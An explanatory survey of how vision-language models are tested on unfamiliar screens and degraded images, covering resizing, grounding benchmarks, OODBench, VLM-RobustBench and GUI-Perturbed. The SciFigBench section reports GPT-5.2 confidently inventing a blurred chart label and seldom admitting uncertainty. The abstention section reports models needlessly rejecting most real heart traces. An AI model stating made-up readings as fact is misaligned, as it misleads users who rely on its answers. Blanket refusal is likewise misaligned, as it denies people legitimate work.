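# Testing vision-language models on unfamiliar interfaces and unusual images

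## How models read a screen and what makes an input unfamiliar

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers first built such models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Many can now also operate software. The model receives a picture of the screen and a request, then replies with a place to click or text to type. An interface is anything a person reads or operates to use a machine, such as an app window, a web page, a game screen or the dial on a boiler. No training set includes every interface, and the examples it does include go out of date when those interfaces are redesigned. How well a model handles screens and images unlike those it learned from therefore matters in practice, and researchers have devised many tests to measure it. Judging those tests requires knowing how a model processes a screenshot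 and what can count as unfamiliar when hardly anyone outside the developer knows what the training images were.

### From screenshot to click

A model might be given a screenshot of a 4K monitor (3840 by 2160 pixels) and the instruction "click the Submit button". Software usually shrinks the image first, because a larger image takes more computation to process. The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, then cuts the image into small square patches. As Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, the encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and relates the patches to one another, so that each patch's numbers reflect its surroundings as well as its own pixels. The results are visual tokens, the units in which the language model receives an image.

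The area of an image that one token covers varies by model. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, appears in many of the tests. It uses a small connecting network to merge each two-by-two block of image features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how models read text from images, gives formulas in which one token covers 32×32 pixels in Qwen3-VL and 28×28 in the older Qwen2.5-VL. The language model reads these tokens along with the instruction and writes its answer piece by piece.

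That answer is text even when it gives a location. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to operate software from screenshots alone. The model writes answers such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down. Anthropic's Claude models return pixel positions instead. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that these refer to the shrunken image, so whoever runs the model has to convert them back to the real screen. A mistake in this conversion can make a click miss even when the model located the target correctly, and a tester who made that mistake would blame the model. For example, on Anthropic's standard setting a 1920×1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456×819. If a developer considers only the limit on the longer side and assumes 1568×882, a click near the right-hand edge lands about 130 pixels too far to the left.

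Shrinking also destroys detail. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives two limits for each model, one on the longer side of the image and one on the number of visual tokens, with one token per 28×28-pixel patch. The standard limits reduce the 4K screenshot to 1456×819 pixels. A toolbar button 16 pixels wide shrinks to about 6 pixels (16 × 1456/3840) and fills less than a twentieth of one patch, so a click four pixels to either side of its centre misses.

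Newer models keep more of an image's detail. Anthropic's higher limits apply to Claude 4.7 and later models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail for GPT-6 Astra, and the default keeps a 4K screenshot at full size. The results below for the same button are calculated from the two companies' rules.

| Model and setting | 4K screenshot after resizing | Width of a 16-pixel button | Patch size |
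|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard limits | 1456×819 | 6 pixels | 28×28 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576×1449 | 11 pixels | 28×28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 2100×1180 | 9 pixels | 32×32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail (default) | 3840×2160 | 16 pixels | 32×32 |

Google's *Media resolution* page for Gemini 4 gives only token counts, about 1,120 for an image by default and 2,240 at the setting meant for computer use. If 2,240 tokens are spread evenly over a 4K screen, each token covers an area about 61 pixels square.

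Two testers can therefore give the same model quite different images of the same screen, so a published score means little without the image settings used. Sending the image at full size doesn't solve every problem, and OpenAI still lists small text, rotated images and precise spatial localization among its models' weak points.

### Grounding, agents and the accessibility tree

Finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to is called grounding. The rest of the task depends on it, since an agent that clicks the wrong thing at step two is working on the wrong screen at step three. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) describe how a model can mistake the formula bar in Google Sheets for the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the window.

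An agent is a model that carries out a task by repeatedly observing a screen and acting on it. To text a friend, for example, it looks at the home screen, taps the messaging app, looks again, picks the contact, and continues until it stops or runs out of steps. A run can fail because of poor grounding, a bad plan or a misread request. Grounding tests avoid this ambiguity by requiring only one click on one screenshot, but they don't measure whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and gone back.

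Many agents receive more than a screenshot. Software can also supply an accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen that exists mainly for blind users' screen readers. It might list a button, its label "Submit" and its position. Cheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of relying on such text: iOS and desktop programs often do not provide it, it can be very long, and it leaves out layout, images and icons. Where it is available, though, it can give an agent most of the information it needs. In *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) ran an agent with the tree alone and with the tree plus screenshots, and found that the screenshots helped in some cases but generally gave no advantage. Models have become better at reading images since 2024, but an agent that has the tree can still find a button by its name in an app whose design it could not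 make out from the pixels. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it can read an unfamiliar screen.

### What the ordinary benchmarks ask

Three benchmarks come up again and again as the standard against which researchers set their harder tests.

Each item in ScreenSpot-v2 pairs a screenshot from a phone, a desktop computer or a website with a short instruction, and the model has to give a single point to click. The click is correct if it falls inside the box that an annotator drew around the target, and the hit rate is the share of clicks that are correct. Cheng and colleagues made the original ScreenSpot, for which annotators chose commonly used apps and operations. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, corrected wrong boxes and ambiguous questions to produce the second version. It has 1,269 items by the count in *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agent training, and most of its screenshots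 are smaller than 2560×1440.

In early 2024, the best model Cheng and colleagues tested on the original benchmark scored 53.4%. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93 to 96% on the second version for the strongest open models it tested, which have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the clicks still counted as errors would have worked. On a web page, for example, clicking a checkbox's label often does the same thing as clicking the box, but the scoring rule rejects it. Yuan and colleagues audited a sample of rejected clicks from 11 models and found that 6.4% of those they could judge would have had the right effect. On web pages, the figure was 14.4%. They estimate that the rule lowers a model's score by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Across 29 papers, the typical gap between a new model and its best predecessor is 1.15 points, so small leads on this benchmark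 are weak evidence that a model is better.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) keeps ScreenSpot's format but uses harder screens. People with at least five years' experience of a program captured their own full working screens at high resolution, with display scaling switched off. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions covering 23 applications, including AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB, and three operating systems. The average target takes up 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a screenshot shrunk to 1456×819, the average target covers roughly one 28×28 patch in ScreenSpot-Pro and thirty in ScreenSpot.

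The best model scored 18.9% when the benchmark came out; Wang and colleagues cite scores of up to 80.5% by 2026. It is unclear how much of the early difficulty came from size and how much from the specialist software. Li and colleagues raised the initial 18.9% to 48.1% without any retraining by searching ever smaller crops of the screen, which suggests that size mattered a great deal. But a second model, GPT-4o, used its knowledge of software to propose where to look, so the gain came from both magnification and that knowledge. The professional programs in ScreenSpot-Pro are also famous, with years of tutorials online, so low scores don't necessarily mean that the screens were unfamiliar to the models.

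AndroidWorld, by Rawles and colleagues, tests agents on 116 whole tasks in 20 Android apps, such as creating a calendar event with a given title, date and length. The agent works on a simulated phone, where it can tap, swipe, type and go back. A program checks the state of the device, for example whether the event exists, so any route to the goal counts. Names, dates and phone numbers change at random from run to run. Most other conditions stay the same. The phone is always a Pixel 6 with Android 13, the apps keep the same versions, and the clock always starts at 15:34 on 15 October 2023.

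Wang and colleagues object to fixed scenes in general because, when the picture never changes, a model that has learned where buttons tend to sit scores the same as one that understands the layout. Either kind of model could therefore get a high score on any of the three.

### Distribution shift, and training data that nobody can inspect

The theory behind tests of unfamiliar input predates vision-language models. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. An input is out of distribution when its appearance or content is unlike the training data. Textbooks distinguish two kinds of shift.

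In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers do not change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. If x is the image and y is the label, P(x) differs between training and use, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Dark mode is a covariate shift for a model trained only on light screens, because it changes the screen's colors but not which button is Submit.

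A semantic shift introduces new kinds of things. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, as a shift in which the test and training labels do not overlap. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it more loosely as a changed relationship between input and target, which would also cover a familiar icon with a new function.

Both definitions assume that somebody can describe the training data. That was reasonable in 2019, when researchers published ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, two well-known tests for programs that sort photographs into categories. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) describes how ImageNet-C applied graded amounts of noise, blur and simulated weather to photographs, while ObjectNet changed viewpoints and backgrounds. Many of the programs had learned from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, so researchers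 could look up what was in the training data.

Testers cannot check whether a particular app was in the training data of a current vision-language model. Even for Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download, the technical report describes the training data only by type. The data comprise about two trillion tokens of text and images, including millions of in-house samples and recordings of software use. Outsiders know even less about the training data for Claude, GPT and Gemini. Choosing test images that are absent from existing training data helps only for a while. Cheng and colleagues took care to do this for ScreenSpot, but the benchmark has been public since January 2024, so later models may have been trained on it.

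Secrecy aside, Lin and colleagues argue that the category-based definition fails even in principle for models trained on the open web, because these models' concepts don't form a finite list that a tester could check for missing ones. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, adds that there is no single training distribution. Developers train a model in stages on different data, so an input may be ordinary for one stage and unfamiliar for another. For example, a factory control panel could appear in many web photographs but in none of the examples from which the model learned to click.

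Testers use several proxies for unfamiliarity, each with its own weakness. One is to choose objects or scenes that people seldom post on the web. Lin and colleagues criticize this approach because a rare category may still be in the training data, and a collection of oddities doesn't resemble what users would show a model. They instead select images by how weakly a model associates an object with the scene around it. Another proxy is altered appearance, as in ImageNet-C. Testers can compare accuracy on the same item before and after the change, so a drop is informative whatever the training data held, but they can only guess how novel the altered version is. A third option is to keep the goal the same but give the agent a newly installed app that it hasn't been prepared for, although the agent's developer may have trained it on screenshots of that app. Finally, testers can make a new display,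 for instance by drawing a clock face or programming a small game. Until someone publishes the test, that exact image cannot have been in the training data, though its elements usually were.

The before-and-after comparison seems the soundest of these approaches for testing whether a model copes with change, because it does not depend on knowing the training data. A purpose-made display comes closest to testing whether a model copes with something new.

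### Five ways an interface can be unfamiliar

"Unfamiliar" covers at least five different things on a screen, and a model may handle one well and another badly.

An interface's look can change through its colours, fonts, icon style, text size or zoom while its elements and their order stay the same. Its layout can also change independently, as when a redesign moves the Submit button from the bottom right to the top left without changing the button's appearance. Both are covariate shifts because the correct target stays the same, but tests do not always separate them. One condition in the study by Wang and colleagues gives a web page a new visual style and shuffles its buttons at the same time, so a loss of accuracy could come from either change.

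A new application changes much more. A different calendar app, for example, has its own look, layout, terms and sequence of steps. Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, using 100 task templates across 52 Android apps. They found that success in the original app did not transfer reliably to others that serve the same goal. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), a study of how agents adapt to unfamiliar apps, describes a version of AndroidWorld that separates a new app, where the interface is unfamiliar, from two cases where only the task changes, either in its details or in its type.

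User content is easy to overlook. Two people with the same phone and apps see different screens if one has three contacts and the other has nine hundred, several with the same first name. AndroidWorld varies the names and dates in its instructions, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of how such tests are designed, points out that the benchmark does not systematically vary the data already in the apps or the visual theme. An agent that does well on a freshly reset phone may never have had to scroll through a long message history.

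The last of the five is the type of display. A pressure gauge, an analogue clock or a strategy game may have no labelled buttons. The information is in the angle of a needle or the position of a piece, there is often no accessibility tree to use instead, and a reader has to know the convention to interpret the picture. This is the closest of the five to a semantic shift. Skill at finding buttons, which the two ScreenSpot benchmarks measure, is least likely to help here.

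## Tests on rare, degraded and incomplete images

Many methods for testing models on screens come from tests on photographs and charts. Some use images unlike those in the model's training data, some use degraded copies of ordinary images, and others hide the detail that the question is about. The first approach is the hardest to get right because developers rarely publish their training data.

### How OODBench chooses its images

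OODBench, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, works around this by letting two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, choose the images. Both learned to match pictures with captions, so they can score how well any label fits an image. The images come from four public collections in which people have already labelled the objects. COCO and LVIS show everyday scenes, while nuScenes and Cityscapes show city streets. The selection has four steps:

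1. CLIP and BLIP-2 each score the fit between an image and the label of an object in it.
2. Each model flags the pair if the score is below 0.05 or if another label fits the image better.
3. Pairs that both models flag form the hard set, and pairs that only one model flags form an easier set.
4. People inspect a sample of the flagged pairs.

A typical flagged object is a book in a photograph of a living room. Someone captioning the photograph would mention the television and the dining table but not the book, so a model gets few examples connecting the word with that kind of scene. The procedure is also meant to flag odd versions of familiar things, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake.

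The score is a proxy for pointwise mutual information, PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))], which is high when image x and label c occur together more often than expected by chance. Lin and colleagues show that a perfectly trained scorer would return τ·PMI(x, c) + b(x), where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. Comparing two labels for the same image cancels b(x). The derivation gives less support to using one cutoff for all images, because b(x) can vary between images. CLIP and BLIP-2 are also far from perfect scorers.

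The finished benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them in the hard set. Each pair yields two questions with opposite answers, for example whether the image contains a book and whether it does not, so a model that always answers yes gets 50%. The negative wording can cause scoring errors. Asked whether the living room did not contain a book, GPT-4o replied "No, the image does not contain a book." This statement is false, but the scoring would count it as correct because it checks only for the word yes or no.

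Lin and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and an early Gemini. The ten models scored 85 to 93% on ordinary pairs, which exclude everything the scorers flagged, and 58 to 69% on the hard set. GPT-4o fell from 92 to 65% and Gemini from 91 to 64%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's hard-set score to 73% but cut GPT-4o's score on ordinary pairs to 78%. Larger models weren't reliably better either. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion version on the hard pairs from three of the four collections.

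### The circularity problem

OODBench selects pairs on which CLIP and BLIP-2 do badly, then finds that vision-language models do badly on them too. Two of the tested models, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, are listed as using a CLIP image encoder, so they may share its weaknesses. Leaving the flagged pairs out of the ordinary set also widens the gap between the two sets. This design therefore accounts for some of the drop, though how much is unclear.

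In one of several checks, Lin and colleagues replaced both scorers, CLIP and BLIP-2, with GroupViT and LiT and repeated the selection on COCO. The accuracy of the four models they retested changed by at most 2.2 points. This rules out a quirk specific to either original scorer, but the replacements also learned by matching images with text, so the check would not detect a weakness common to all such models.

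Lin and colleagues also compared the hard set with images that an object detector found difficult. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard pairs from COCO, about 4%, appeared in both. The detector's images lowered models' scores by 6 to 33 points, while OODBench's lowered them by 12 to 28. The researchers take the narrower range as a sign of a real distribution shift. One would also expect a narrower range if the scorers had picked out a weakness that all the models share.

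In the most convincing check, which does not depend on model behavior, Lin and colleagues applied their selection rules to COCO's training images and then searched the published training text of 50 open models for mentions of the flagged objects in those images. For 49 of the 50, the estimated share of object-image pairs with a mention was under 5%, even at the top of its confidence interval. So the training text does tend to omit these objects. But the models had seen the photographs, and the flagged objects include common ones such as books and cups. For GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are secret, the only evidence is that their scores fall by similar amounts, and relying on it assumes that a fall in accuracy indicates unfamiliar data.

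OODBench is best read as a test of whether models notice things that captions leave out. Failing to notice them is a weakness that matters for self-driving cars, but a low score does not show that the images were new to the model.

### Damaged images and visual gain

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, avoids the selection problem by damaging ordinary images and measuring the net drop, which is accuracy before a change minus accuracy after it. Its 49 types of change include blur, noise, weather, compression, geometric distortion, blocked-out areas, altered colors, changed resolution and added text or borders. Forty-two come in low, medium and high severity. The other seven, such as greyscale and mirror flips, are on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

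The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are closer to university exam questions.

A model can often guess an answer from the wording of the question, in which case damaging the image does little to lower its accuracy. Saxena and colleagues measure how much a model relies on the image by its visual gain, which is its accuracy with the clean image minus its accuracy with no image. Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model can therefore look robust to image damage on MMMU-Pro because it barely uses the images. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and its average accuracy there was slightly higher with damaged images than with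 clean ones.

Dividing the net drop by the visual gain gives the share of the image's benefit that the damage destroys. At its harshest setting, upsampling, a form of resampling, destroyed 66% of that benefit on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro, although the drop in points was much larger on MMBench. That setting and elastic distortion, which warps the image as if it were printed on rubber, were among the most harmful changes. The largest net drop for any model was 34 points.

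Milder changes had some surprising effects, shown here as average net drops in percentage points.

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colors | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Glass blur scrambles neighboring pixels, like frosted glass. At its lowest severity, it hurt performance far more than the strongest darkening, which lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points. It sometimes hurt performance more at low severity than at high. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will perform on it. Saxena and colleagues suggest that moving or blending pixels disrupts the patches the encoder turns into tokens, whereas noise and dimming leave shapes in place. They did not test this explanation directly.

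The results on flipped images need more caution because a mirror image swaps left and right and reverses any writing. The original answer is therefore no longer correct for some questions, and part of the drop may come from errors in the answer key. Small differences on MMMU-Pro also mean little, since two points is about eleven questions.

### Whether a model admits that it cannot see

A wrong answer does less damage if the model indicates that it is unsure. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) tested whether models would abstain when a line in the prompt told them to answer "unknown" if they could not confidently classify an image. The detailed results below come from the preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), which covers GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and several Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models.

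The extra line, which let models abstain, worked well on photographs. In one test, 1,800 images each belonged to one of ten permitted categories, such as dog or automobile, and 1,200 belonged to none. The models rejected 72 to 99% of the images outside these categories, and at least 96% of the images they rejected were in fact outside them. In another test, on noisy photographs, having the option to abstain made models much more accurate on the images they chose to answer. Larger and newer models sometimes abstained without being told that they could.

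Results were more mixed for electrocardiograms. Wang and Nalisnick combined 1,000 real heart traces with 500 images of random lines and asked the models to classify the real ones as normal or abnormal and reject the rest. GPT-4o-mini rejected every random image, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, which implies that it also rejected roughly 890 of the real traces. Qwen2 7B rejected nearly all the random images and almost none of the real traces. An abstention test has to count needless refusals, or a model that rejects nearly everything will score highest.

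The option to abstain barely helped with galaxies. The images came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort galaxies by shape, so the researchers knew how much people had disagreed about each one. The models became less accurate as disagreement rose. To find out why the option helped so little, Wang and Nalisnick had each model caption the same image repeatedly and measured how much the captions varied, using one minus their average similarity. Captions of photographs varied more as noise increased, and varied most for the images that the models rejected. But captions of galaxies varied by about the same amount however much the volunteers disagreed, so they gave no sign that the models had detected the ambiguity.

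Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to missing knowledge of astronomy. Their explanation fits a result in *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (Drozdova, Kinakh and colleagues, 2025), where training only 15 million of a Qwen-VL model's parameters brought its error rate on radio astronomy images to 3%. The model could evidently detect the relevant features once it had learned which ones mattered. Before such training, the models' answers shifted with trivial changes to the prompt. The low error rate also doesn't show that the trained model learned when to abstain.

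Users seldom tell a model that it may decline to answer, and newer tests reflect this. For example, *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a test called VAD-R, whose prompts give no hint that the evidence may be insufficient.

### Blurring one label in a chart

SciFigBench tests the same kind of honesty on images that are clear except for one crucial spot. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, collected 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers and blurred single elements. Human reviewers confirmed whether a reader could still work out each missing element. A model should infer the element if it is recoverable, such as a number in a regular series on an axis, and say so if it isn't, as is usually the case with a category name in a bar chart.

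Oamen and colleagues blurred the label "Academic Funding" in one chart. GPT-5.2 read it as "Customer Support", a category that was not in the chart, and expressed no doubt. The two strongest of the eight models tested differed sharply in how often they made this kind of error.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of chart descriptions, out of 100 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Admits uncertainty about an unrecoverable element when asked directly | 8% | 71% |
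| Admits it in an open-ended description | 23% | 59% |
| Correct among answers given for recoverable elements, when asked directly | 59% | 66% |

None of the other six models, which included Llama 4 Maverick and three sizes of Qwen3-VL, admitted uncertainty more than 19% of the time when asked directly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described images almost equally well but differed widely in how often they admitted uncertainty. Because this rate varies so much between equally capable models, it could easily change from one version to the next, and both models now have successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

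GPT-5.2 admitted uncertainty less often when asked direct questions than when describing images freely. Oamen and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness pushes models to give a definite answer when asked for one, but their experiment cannot separate this from other causes. GPT-4o graded the answers, and human graders agreed well with its ranking of the models on description quality.

Without the recoverable elements, a model could earn a perfect score by refusing every question about a blurred area. When models answered questions about recoverable elements, between 14 and 66% of their answers were correct, compared with 5 to 14% for unrecoverable ones. So the models used the surrounding chart when it helped, but most still answered questions about elements that couldn't be recovered from it.

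### What carries over to screens

Results for photographs are likely to understate how much blurring and resizing reduce a model's accuracy on screenshots. A dog in a photograph covers thousands of pixels and is still recognizable when some of them are wrong, but a decimal point on a screen may be the only difference between a payment of 10.00 and one of 1000.

The kinds of damage that matter also differ, because screenshots are routinely resized but are not affected by fog or rain. In VLM-RobustBench, the harshest reduction in resolution lowered MMBench scores by 4.9 points for the Qwen models and 9.7 points for the InternVL models. A test on dense interface text would be a better guide to the loss on screens than either figure.

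OODBench's selection method would probably transfer badly to interfaces. Almost every button is the sort of minor object that captions leave out, so CLIP might flag an ordinary Save button as well as an unusual control. Lin and colleagues warn that other domains, such as medical images, need their own definitions of what is out of distribution.

Visual gain would transfer more easily to interface tests. A tester could ask the model to click on targets without giving it the screenshot, count the hits, and subtract them from its score with the screenshot. Any hits without the screenshot would come from learned layout patterns, such as a search bar near the top.

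An interface test could also blur labels, as SciFigBench does. If a dialog box asks whether to save a file and shows a readable "Don't save" beside a blurred button, a model can infer what the blurred button does. If both buttons are blurred, the model should stop or ask for a clearer image. ScreenSpot-v2 could not score either response as correct because it accepts only a point to click, and a model that guessed between the two buttons would be right about half the time.

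## Tests that change one property of a familiar screen

As with a photograph, a tester can record where a model clicks on a screen, change the screen or the instruction, and check whether the new click still lands on the target. Researchers call such a change a perturbation if the correct outcome stays the same. Changing only one property can be difficult. Zooming out of a page, for example, makes a button smaller and also moves it.

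### How GUI-Perturbed alters a web page

GUI-Perturbed, by Wang and colleagues, alters web pages that an earlier project, Mind2Web, saved together with their code. A browser can therefore redraw each altered page correctly, which would be impossible with only a picture of it. The idea of altering the pages comes from domain randomization, a robotics technique in which engineers randomly vary the textures, lighting and colors of a simulation so that a robot trained in it can't rely on one fixed look.

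Each test item is one step of a web task, such as pressing a particular button. A program prepares it as follows:

1. It opens the saved page in a browser and either leaves it alone, restyles it, scales it to 70% or shrinks its text.
2. It finds the target on the page and records the box around it.
3. It writes two instructions. The direct one names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and the relational one gives the target's position relative to the nearest other control ("Click on the button above 'Email'").
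4. It saves a screenshot.

Reviewers kept an item only if all four versions of the page looked reasonably realistic and had a correct box and an unambiguous instruction. The final set has 390 items, each with four screenshots and two kinds of instruction.

The alterations vary in strength. Restyling applies a random design theme and shuffles the buttons. Text shrinks to 80% of its size but never below size 11, so size-12 text barely changes. The program picks the landmark for the relational instruction after altering the page, so shuffling can give a target a new neighbor and therefore a new instruction. When that happens, the test compares clicks made in response to different instructions.

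Wang and colleagues tested three open models with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the same model after extensive further training on software screens, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks. Each model answered once with written reasoning and once without. Three models, two kinds of instruction and two ways of answering give 12 comparisons for every alteration, with 390 pairs each.

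### Measuring what changed

The net drop in hit rate can understate how many results change, because items that get worse and items that get better cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, the share of items whose result changes in either direction. If, out of n pairs, b items go from hit to miss and c go from miss to hit, the flip rate is (b + c)/n and the net drop is (b − c)/n.

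McNemar's test estimates whether a net drop could be due to chance. It uses only the items whose result changed. If the alteration had no systematic effect, these items should split about evenly between worse and better. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of items that got worse and better. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. When fewer than 25 results change, Wang and colleagues use an exact calculation instead.

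The two results below are invented. Both have the same flip rate, but only the first would be evidence that the alteration harms performance.

| Invented result for 390 pairs | Flip rate | Net drop | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 worse, 30 better | 20.5% | 5.1 points | 4.5 | about 0.03 |
| 42 worse, 38 better | 20.5% | 1.0 point | 0.1 | about 0.74 |

With only 390 pairs, the test would usually miss a real loss of two points. If 39 results change, the split has to be at least 27 to 12 to reach significance, which is a net drop of 3.8 points.

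The flip rate may also include results that would change even if the model saw the identical screenshot twice. Wang and colleagues report two average hit rates for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5 on the original pages, 63.0% and 63.3%, so its answers seem to vary slightly between runs. Repeating the test on unaltered pages would show how many flips to expect without any alteration.

### Results for three small models

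The table shows hit rates on the original pages and the net drop, in percentage points, after zooming out to 70%. Each figure is the average of the runs with and without reasoning.

| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction | Drop from zoom, direct | Drop from zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
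| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 3.6 | 7.9 |

Changing the instructions had by far the largest effect. Describing a target by its neighbor instead of by name lowered scores by 27 to 56 points, even on unaltered pages. UI-TARS-1.5 scored higher than its parent model when instructions named the target but 10 points lower when they described it by its neighbor, so its training on software screens may have improved its matching of names but weakened its handling of spatial relations.

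Zooming out lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Across the 12 comparisons, 485 results got worse and 241 got better, and the drop was statistically significant in nine comparisons. Restyling changed nearly as many results (14.9%, compared with 15.5% for zoom), but 378 got worse and 320 got better, a net drop of 1.2 points. The change was significant in one of the 12 restyling comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. Smaller text changed about 11% of results and had no significant effect in any comparison.

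A high flip rate still matters to someone who relies on an agent. After a redesign, the agent may succeed about as often as before but fail on different buttons, including ones its owner had already checked.

Written reasoning helped UI-TARS-1.5 with relational instructions, narrowing its gap between the two kinds of instruction from 63 to 49 points. The screenshots were the same with and without reasoning, so part of the original failure had a cause other than perception. GTA1, however, did worse with reasoning on both kinds. Wang and colleagues suggest that either its reinforcement learning or its training to answer with bare coordinates could be responsible.

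### Do the models memorize positions?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized where things sit on a page at a fixed scale. As evidence, they describe clicks on zoomed-out pages that landed where the target had been before the zoom. They don't report how often this happened, and other explanations also fit the zoom result.

At 70% zoom, a button covers about half its former area, because its width and height both shrink to 70% (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Shrinking alone can lower accuracy. *GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared phone screenshots with smaller copies of the same screenshots, and the average hit rate of ten open models fell from 94.8% on the originals to 85.4% on the copies. The rate rose to 92.2% when the models got a second look at an enlarged crop around their first guess. The study concerns smart glasses, and its shrinkage may not match a 70%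 zoom, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in GUI-Perturbed came from size.

The restyling result is also evidence against the idea that models rely on memorized positions. If models clicked where a button used to be, shuffling the buttons should have lowered their performance, but the net drop was close to zero. This evidence is limited because a shuffled button may only trade places with another one nearby.

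A more direct test moves a target without shrinking it. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted icons onto ten screenshots, moved them through a grid of 1,600 positions and asked five open models to click them. Each model had its own weak regions. Accuracy fell below 80% in 63% of the positions for UI-TARS-1.5, compared with 46% for GTA1 and 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

They then shifted real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of professional software, so that whatever ran off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving a target into the weakest fifth of positions lowered the five models' accuracy by 17.6 points on average. Accuracy fell by 28.8 points for UI-TARS-1.5 and 30.2 for GTA1. Similar shifts that didn't move the target into or out of a weak region changed average accuracy by less than a point, so the odd look of a shifted screenshot can't explain the drop.

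Position clearly matters for two of the three models in GUI-Perturbed, but having a weak region of the screen is different from remembering where the Submit button usually sits. A model with a weak region struggles with any target there, including an icon that someone has just pasted in. In a *ScreenHaystack* experiment on how such regions arise, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 77.4% on a simple clicking test after training on examples with no targets in one area of the screen. It scored about 95% when the training examples lacked only certain horizontal or only certain vertical positions. An uneven spread of targets in the training data can therefore create a weak region without the model memorizing any particular page.

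The relational results are also weak evidence for memorization. Finding the button above "Email" requires locating "Email" first, which is an extra step on any screen. Wang and colleagues report no human scores on these items, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the difficulty of the task. The drop also appears on unaltered pages, which points to a missing skill rather than trouble with an unfamiliar look.

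In relative terms, zoom reduced each model's hit rate by 11 to 15% on relational instructions, compared with 4 to 7% on direct ones. Memorized positions could explain the larger drop on relational instructions, but so could size, because the model has to find a shrunken landmark as well as a shrunken target.

Finally, all three models descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they could share its flaws. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

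Varying size and position separately could explain much of the zoom result. Testers would shrink a target without moving it, then move it without shrinking it, and count how many misses land on its old position. Until someone does this, the zoom result shows that these models are sensitive to a common browser setting but not why.

### Overlapping windows

GUI-Perturbed shows one web page at a time, but people often work with several windows open. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) built the crowded desktops in *WinDeskGround* from 585 real screenshots of program windows. Their software pastes a target window and several others, at their original sizes, onto a standard Windows 11 background of 2560×1440 pixels. It controls the number of windows, how much of the target remains visible and how closely elements in the other windows resemble the target. The benchmark has 1,356 instructions, and the researchers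 tested five open models on it, including UI-TARS-1.5.

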